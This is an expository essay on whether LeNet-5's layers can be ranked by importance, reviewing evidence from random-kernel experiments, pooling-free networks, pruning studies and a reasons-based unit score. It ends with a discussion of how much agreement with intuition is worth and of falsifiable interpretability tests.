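Liang and colleagues rank convolution layers first, dense layers next and pooling layers last, and say that this fits the purpose of LeNet-5's design. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues gave their layers purposes but did not rank them. LeCun (2006) repeated two of these purposes in slides about a close relative of LeNet-5: convolution layers detect features, and subsampling layers make the network less sensitive to small distortions. A layer can serve its purpose well and still be easy to replace, so the ranking requires further claims, for example that a network depends more on its kernels than on its dense weights, and that it can most easily do without pooling. Researchers have tested such claims without Koopman scores, by training networks that lack the part in question or by pruning networks that have it.

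### Kernels that nobody trained

Random kernels keep the structure of a convolution layer, with its small patches and shared weights, but remove what the kernels learned.

In *What is the best multi-stage architecture for object recognition?* (2009), Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues built a network with one convolution layer of random kernels, followed by pooling, and trained only a linear classifier on its output. The network recognized 53% of the objects in Caltech101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, according to *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011). Training the kernels as well raised this only to 54.2%.

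Saxe and colleagues explain why random kernels can do so well. They analyze a pooling unit that sums the squares of a kernel's outputs over a region. If the kernel wraps around at the region's edges, the unit responds most strongly to regular stripes, wherever the stripes start. The width of the stripes depends on the kernel. This holds for any kernel, including a random one, that doesn't respond most strongly to a uniform input. Without the wrapping, stripes are still close to the best input.

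This example uses a kernel with the arbitrary weights 1 and −2, and a row of four pixels that wraps around. The inputs in the table are equally strong, since each input's squared pixel values sum to 1.

| Input | Pixels | Pooling unit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine stripes | ½, −½, ½, −½ | 9 |
| Fine stripes, moved by one pixel | −½, ½, −½, ½ | 9 |
| Broad stripes | ½, ½, −½, −½ | 5 |
| Single spot | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |
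| Uniform | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 |

The unit detects fine stripes regardless of their position, although nobody chose its weights to do this. LeNet-5's pooling layers don't square their inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

To measure how much weight sharing contributes, Saxe and colleagues compared networks that share random kernels across positions with versions that use a different random kernel at every position. Over 11 architectures, shared kernels were better by an average of 3.8 percentage points on NORB, a set of pictures of toys, and by 1.5 points on a grayscale version of CIFAR-10. These gains are small, but LeCun and colleagues also expected convolution to reduce the number of examples a network needs to learn its weights, and this test can't show that benefit because random kernels aren't trained.

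Training the kernels improved every architecture. On grayscale CIFAR-10, the best trained network reached 59.5% accuracy and the best network with random kernels reached 53.2%. However, many trained networks did worse than random networks with a different kernel size, pooling size or step between positions. Saxe and colleagues suggest also reporting a network's accuracy with random weights, to separate the contributions of architecture and learning.

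Trained kernels may hardly be necessary for classifying handwritten digits. The network in *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018) classified 99.4% of MNIST's test digits correctly with random kernels, compared with about 99.05% for the fully trained LeNet-5 of 1998. The two designs are very different, so LeNet-5 might do much worse with random kernels. But high accuracy on digits is not enough to show that a network needs trained kernels.

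Random layers can also fail completely. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), a deep network whose first three layers had random weights didn't converge in training and did no better than guessing. Different layer sizes or starting weights might have helped.

### Learning to mix random kernels

Experiments on newer networks show more clearly when random kernels are enough. Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze the kernels of standard networks at their random starting weights and trained everything else, including the 1 × 1 convolutions. A 1 × 1 convolution computes a weighted sum of the feature maps at each position, without using neighboring positions.

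| Loss of accuracy with frozen random kernels | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with 1 × 1 convolutions after the frozen kernels | 1.6 to 1.9 points | 3.2 to 8.2 points |
| Networks without them | at least 16 points | 35.3 points (ResNet-18) |

The 1 × 1 convolutions matter because mixing two feature maps has the same effect as mixing the kernels that produced them. Suppose two random kernels have the weights (2, 1) and (1, 1). If the 1 × 1 convolution multiplies the first map by 2 and the second by −3, the result is the map that the kernel (1, −1), a simple edge detector, would produce. The equivalence is exact only if no ReLU or normalization comes between the two layers.

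Gavrikov and Keuper also added such mixing layers to a small ResNet, with nothing in between, and gave it 128 times as many random kernels. This network reached 91.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 61.31% on CIFAR-100, compared with 91.60% and 60.84% for the ordinary trained network. The CIFAR-10 gap is slightly larger than the variation between runs, and the CIFAR-100 gap is smaller than that variation. The random kernels were about as good as the trained ones, and perhaps slightly better.

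A network with random kernels therefore still learns what to detect, but in the mixing layer. If we score the two layers separately, the kernels would seem to need no training. We could also multiply the two layers' weights together, which gives a single convolution layer with learned kernels. How much credit we assign to a convolution layer's learned weights thus depends partly on whether we count the mixing layer as part of it.

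Fixed kernels can do almost as well as trained ones in a modern network. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, replaced the spatial kernels of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a recent convolutional network, with eight fixed ones that blur the image, sharpen it or detect edges. The network's accuracy on ImageNet was 82.54%, compared with 82.79% when it learned its own kernels. Earlier work had found the eight patterns by sorting and reducing millions of trained kernels, and Lindeberg and colleagues then described them with formulas. The result is good evidence that a new network doesn't have to learn its own spatial patterns, but finding these patterns required training other networks.

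LeNet-5 has no 1 × 1 convolutions. C3 combines maps from S2, but only after a squashing function and pooling. In this respect, LeNet-5 resembles the networks that lost at least 16 points, although digits are much easier to classify than photographs. Freezing C1 and C3 at random weights and training the remaining layers would take little compute and would show how much LeNet-5's learned kernels contribute.

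These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that resetting an early layer ruins a trained VGG network. When the kernels are random from the start, later layers can adapt to them during training, but after a reset the later layers receive feature maps they were not trained on.

### Networks without pooling

A network can also shrink its feature maps with strided convolution, which moves a kernel two pixels at a time instead of one. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) used this to remove max pooling from three small networks for CIFAR-10. The table gives the networks' error rates.

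| Version | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pooling | 12.47% | 10.20% | 9.74% |
| Pooling removed, larger steps in the layer before it | 13.46% | 10.98% | 10.19% |
| Pooling replaced by a new strided convolution layer | 10.30% | 9.10% | 9.08% |
| Pooling kept, new convolution layer added before it | 10.21% | 9.33% | 9.31% |

Replacing pooling with a new layer lowered the error in all three networks, but this comparison is unfair because the new layer also adds weights. The last row is a better comparison, since those networks have an additional convolution layer as well as pooling. In that comparison, pooling is slightly better in network A and slightly worse in B and C. Removing pooling without adding a layer raised the error by 0.45 to 0.99 points.

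These networks could do without pooling layers, but they still had to reduce the size of their maps. The same distinction matters in LeNet-5. In the textbook version, S2 averages each 2 by 2 block and passes the result directly to C3. We could delete S2 and replace C3's kernels with 10 by 10 kernels that move two pixels at a time, made by dividing each original weight by four and copying it into a 2 by 2 block. The network would compute exactly the same function, but a layer-by-layer ranking would no longer list S2's averaging and downsampling separately, because C3 would do both.

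Designers intended pooling to make networks tolerate shifts and distortions. Suppose a row of a feature map contains a single 1 and pooling averages pairs of positions. Moving the 1 from position 5 to position 6 doesn't change the pooled row, because both positions belong to the same pair, but moving it from 6 to 7 shifts the pooled value to the next pair. About half of all one-pixel shifts therefore leave the pooled row unchanged.

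In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (2018), Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues tested whether networks need pooling to be stable under small image deformations. They warped images slightly and measured how much each layer's activity changed. Before training, networks with pooling were more stable than those without. After training, both kinds had similar patterns of stability across their layers.

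Networks without pooling can become stable by learning smoother kernels, in which neighboring weights are similar. If a bright spot moves from the second to the third position under the kernel (2, 3, 3, 2), the response stays at 3, but under (3, −2, 3, −2) it jumps from −2 to 3. Ruderman and colleagues also found that the amount of stability a network learns depends on its task, so pooling can provide more stability than the task requires.

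LeCun and colleagues were therefore right that pooling gives a network tolerance, but the trained networks in these experiments could get it another way. Neither experiment tested LeNet-5. It has little spare capacity in C1, so the six kernels there might have trouble doing the work of S2.

A layer's number of weights is a poor indicator of whether it matters. ReLU has no weights, but removing every ReLU from a network of only dense layers and ReLUs would reduce it to a single linear layer. A pooling layer without weights still determines which details later layers receive. Re-initialization and pruning by weight size can't score layers without weights, so their absence from those rankings isn't evidence that they are unimportant.

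### What pruning leaves of LeNet-5

If dense layers contribute less than convolution layers, we might expect pruning to remove a larger share of their weights. Han, Pool and colleagues (2015) pruned a LeNet-5 in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*. They trained the network, deleted the weights closest to zero, retrained the rest and repeated these steps.

Their network was the version distributed with Caffe, a software library, not the 1998 original. It has 20 kernels in its first convolution layer, 50 in its second, a dense layer of 500 units and ten outputs. The layer names in the table are descriptive because this version has no C5 or F6.

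| Layer | Weights before | Share kept | Weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 500 | 66% | 330 |
| Second convolution | 25,000 | 12% | 3,000 |
| Hidden dense | 400,000 | 8% | 32,000 |
| Output, dense | 5,000 | 19% | 950 |

The pruned network kept about 8% of its weights, and its error fell from 0.80% to 0.77%. The convolution layers together kept 13% of their weights and the dense layers 8%, which fits the expected order. The individual layers don't fit it, because the output layer kept a larger share than the second convolution layer. The hidden dense layer kept by far the largest number of weights.

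The first convolution layer may keep so many of its weights because it is small and reuses them. Each weight affects 576 positions in a feature map, while a weight in a dense layer affects one unit. Layer size probably matters even without convolution. In a dense MNIST network with two hidden layers, Han, Pool and colleagues kept 8%, 9% and 26% of the weights in the three layers, with the highest share again in the smallest layer. The shares also depend on the cutoff for deletion, which the researchers set for each layer in proportion to the spread of its weights.

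The conclusion reverses if we count the hidden dense layer as a convolution layer. This is as reasonable as counting C5 as one in the 1998 network, because each of the hidden layer's 500 units also covers its input maps completely.

| How we classify the hidden layer | Convolution weights kept | Dense weights kept |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 13% | 8% |
| Convolution | 8% | 19% |

The network and the pruning are the same in both rows. In his 2006 slides, LeCun labels the corresponding step in that network a 5 by 5 convolution, so the second row's reading has a precedent.

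In *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017) trained the Caffe version of LeNet-5 with two methods that push all the weights in an unnecessary kernel or unit toward zero together, so that it can be deleted whole. They also compared these methods with group lasso, an older method that penalizes groups of weights. The pruned networks all had an error of about 1%.

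| Method | First convolution (of 20) | Second convolution (of 50) | Hidden dense (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Bayesian method | 8 kernels | 13 kernels | 13 units |
| Second Bayesian method | 5 kernels | 10 kernels | 16 units |
| Group lasso | 3 kernels | 12 kernels | 500 units |

The Bayesian methods kept 20% to 40% of the kernels in each convolution layer but only about 3% of the dense units. Group lasso reached similar accuracy while keeping fewer first-layer kernels and all the dense units. A network can evidently trade one kind of layer for the other, so the Bayesian counts are not strong evidence for ranking convolution above dense layers. They describe a compact solution that one method found, not how much each layer contributed before pruning.

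Pruning shows that the hidden dense layer had far more units than necessary, but all information about the digit still passes through the 13 or 16 that remain.

### A score that puts the dense layers ahead

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, scored the units of another LeNet and got a ranking nearly opposite to that of Liang and colleagues. Their version has two convolution layers with 3 by 3 kernels, 32 in the first and 64 in the second, then one max-pooling layer, a dense layer of 128 units and ten outputs. It classified more than 99% of MNIST's test digits correctly.

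They treat each unit as a reason for or against a proposition, such as "the image shows a 3". They start with a set of test images, all equally likely, and reweight every image by e^a, where a is the unit's activation for that image. If the unit responds mainly to 3s, the reweighting makes 3s more likely. The strength of the reason is

strength = ½ log (odds of a 3 after reweighting / odds of a 3 before).

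Suppose one of four images shows a 3. A unit has an activation of 2 for the 3 and 0 for the others. The odds of a 3 rise from 1/3 to e²/3, so the strength is ½ log e² = 1. A unit that responds equally to all four images has a strength of 0, and one that responds only to the three images without a 3 has a negative strength.

Hornischer and Leitgeb used 1,024 test images and found low strengths in the early layers and higher ones, both positive and negative, in the later layers. They consider this consistent with the usual account of convolutional networks, in which early layers detect simple shapes and later layers represent more abstract features. When they reduced each layer's activity to two dimensions, images of the same digit clustered clearly in the hidden dense layer but not in the first convolution layer.

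Hornischer and Leitgeb then tested the scores by changing activations in the hidden dense layer. For images of a given digit, they altered the 20 units that counted most strongly against that digit. For every digit except 1, the network no longer recognized the digit in any of the images. Getting the network to classify an image of one digit as another particular digit was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. These results support the scores within that layer. But they didn't intervene on the convolution layers, so the experiment can't show whether low strengths there mean that those layers matter less.

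Layers may not matter in the way their designers intended. A kernel that detects vertical strokes responds to 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s, so it is only a weak reason for any one digit, even if the dense layers can't distinguish these digits without it. The strength of a reason measures how closely a unit's activity is tied to a category, much like the selectivity index. It also depends on the arbitrary scale of the unit's activations. Doubling the activations in the example raises the strength from 1 to 2.

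Liang and colleagues gave convolution layers the most credit, while Hornischer and Leitgeb found the strongest reasons in later, dense layers. Both could be correct, because the two scores measure different things. But each ranking seemed to fit what people already believed about such networks, which should worry anyone who relies on intuition.

### How much is agreement with intuition worth?

When we know what a component does, intuition is a useful minimum check on a method for assigning credit. For example, training makes the output unit for the digit 3 respond to 3s. Hornischer and Leitgeb confirmed that each output unit was a strong reason for its own digit and that the other output units were strong reasons against it. A method that failed this test would almost certainly contain an error. A score that gave credit to a kernel with no outgoing connections would be just as suspect.

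In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos call intuition essential for building understanding, and they prefer an intuitive method to an unintuitive one if the two are otherwise equal. But they object to intuitions that nobody has verified.

Agreement supports a score only to the extent that a faithful score is more likely to agree than an unfaithful one. Suppose we start out 50% confident that a score is faithful, and a faithful score has a 90% chance of ranking convolution first, dense layers second and pooling last. Three types of layer can be ranked in six orders, so an unfaithful score that ranked them at random would have a one in six chance of producing this order. Seeing this order would raise our confidence from 50% to 84%.

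| Chance that an unfaithful score would match | Confidence after a match |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 84% |
| 1 in 2 | 64% |
| 8 in 10 | 53% |

The Koopman score may belong in the last row. The calculations with determinants showed that plain averaging almost guarantees that pooling comes last, and that layer widths can put convolution first. If an uninformative score would probably produce the expected ranking too, that ranking is hardly evidence for the Koopman score. The exact percentages are only illustrative.

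The second row covers the case where people decide which rankings make sense after seeing the scores. If they would accept three of the six possible orders, a random score has a 50% chance of seeming right. Other orders for LeNet-5 aren't hard to defend. Dense layers could rank first because they combine all the evidence and hold most of the weights, or pooling could rank above them because an image classifier has to tolerate shifts. Liang and colleagues don't say whether they wrote down their expectation before computing the scores, or which result would have counted against the method.

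Plausible explanations can also be useless for predicting what a network will do. Saliency maps can look right without describing the network, and Leavitt and Morcos cite two studies that tested whether the maps help people predict its answers. The maps didn't help in one study and helped only a little in the other.

A test based on intuition also rejects results that are surprising but true. Leavitt and Morcos give an example from statistics. In a 1,000-dimensional normal distribution, almost all the points lie in a thin shell between 29 and 34 standard deviations from the center. Most people picture a normal distribution as a hill, with most of its points near the center. Someone who checked a program that samples from the 1,000-dimensional one by looking for a cluster in the middle would reject a correct program.

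The same could happen with neural networks. Ablation and training experiments found that networks often rely much less than expected on units that respond to a single category, although intuition suggests these units should matter most. If researchers had judged ablation by whether it agreed with intuition, they might have concluded that it was faulty. Saxe and colleagues likewise introduce the success of random kernels as an anomaly, and they arrived at a theorem because they tried to explain it instead of dismissing it.

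### Predictions that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos recommend using intuition to form hypotheses and then testing them, and they show how to improve a weak hypothesis in steps. Their weak example, that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function, is too vague to test. A better version predicts that ablating such neurons will lower accuracy. The strongest version also includes a rival explanation and a result that would distinguish the two.

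Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, similarly demand that claims about a network's inner workings be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They give the example of a translation model whose training texts mention male doctors, but no female doctors and no other men. A neuron in this model that is active for every doctor could represent either doctors or men. Only a sentence unlike those in the training texts, about a female doctor or a man who isn't a doctor, can show which.

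LeNet-5 has the same problem. If C5 counts as dense, the network's two convolution layers are also the only layers that enlarge their input, so scoring the same architecture again can't show whether their type or their size explains their high Koopman scores.

Giving C5 1,200 units instead of 120 would test whether size or layer type drives the Koopman score, because this dense layer would then enlarge its 400-number input instead of shrinking it. C5's credit should change sharply and could overtake that of the convolution layers if size drives the score, but should stay behind theirs if layer type does. A second experiment could test whether the scores also show which layers the network depends on. One could use the scores to predict which layer would do the most damage if reset to its starting weights, then reset C1, C3, C5 and F6 one at a time in several trained copies.
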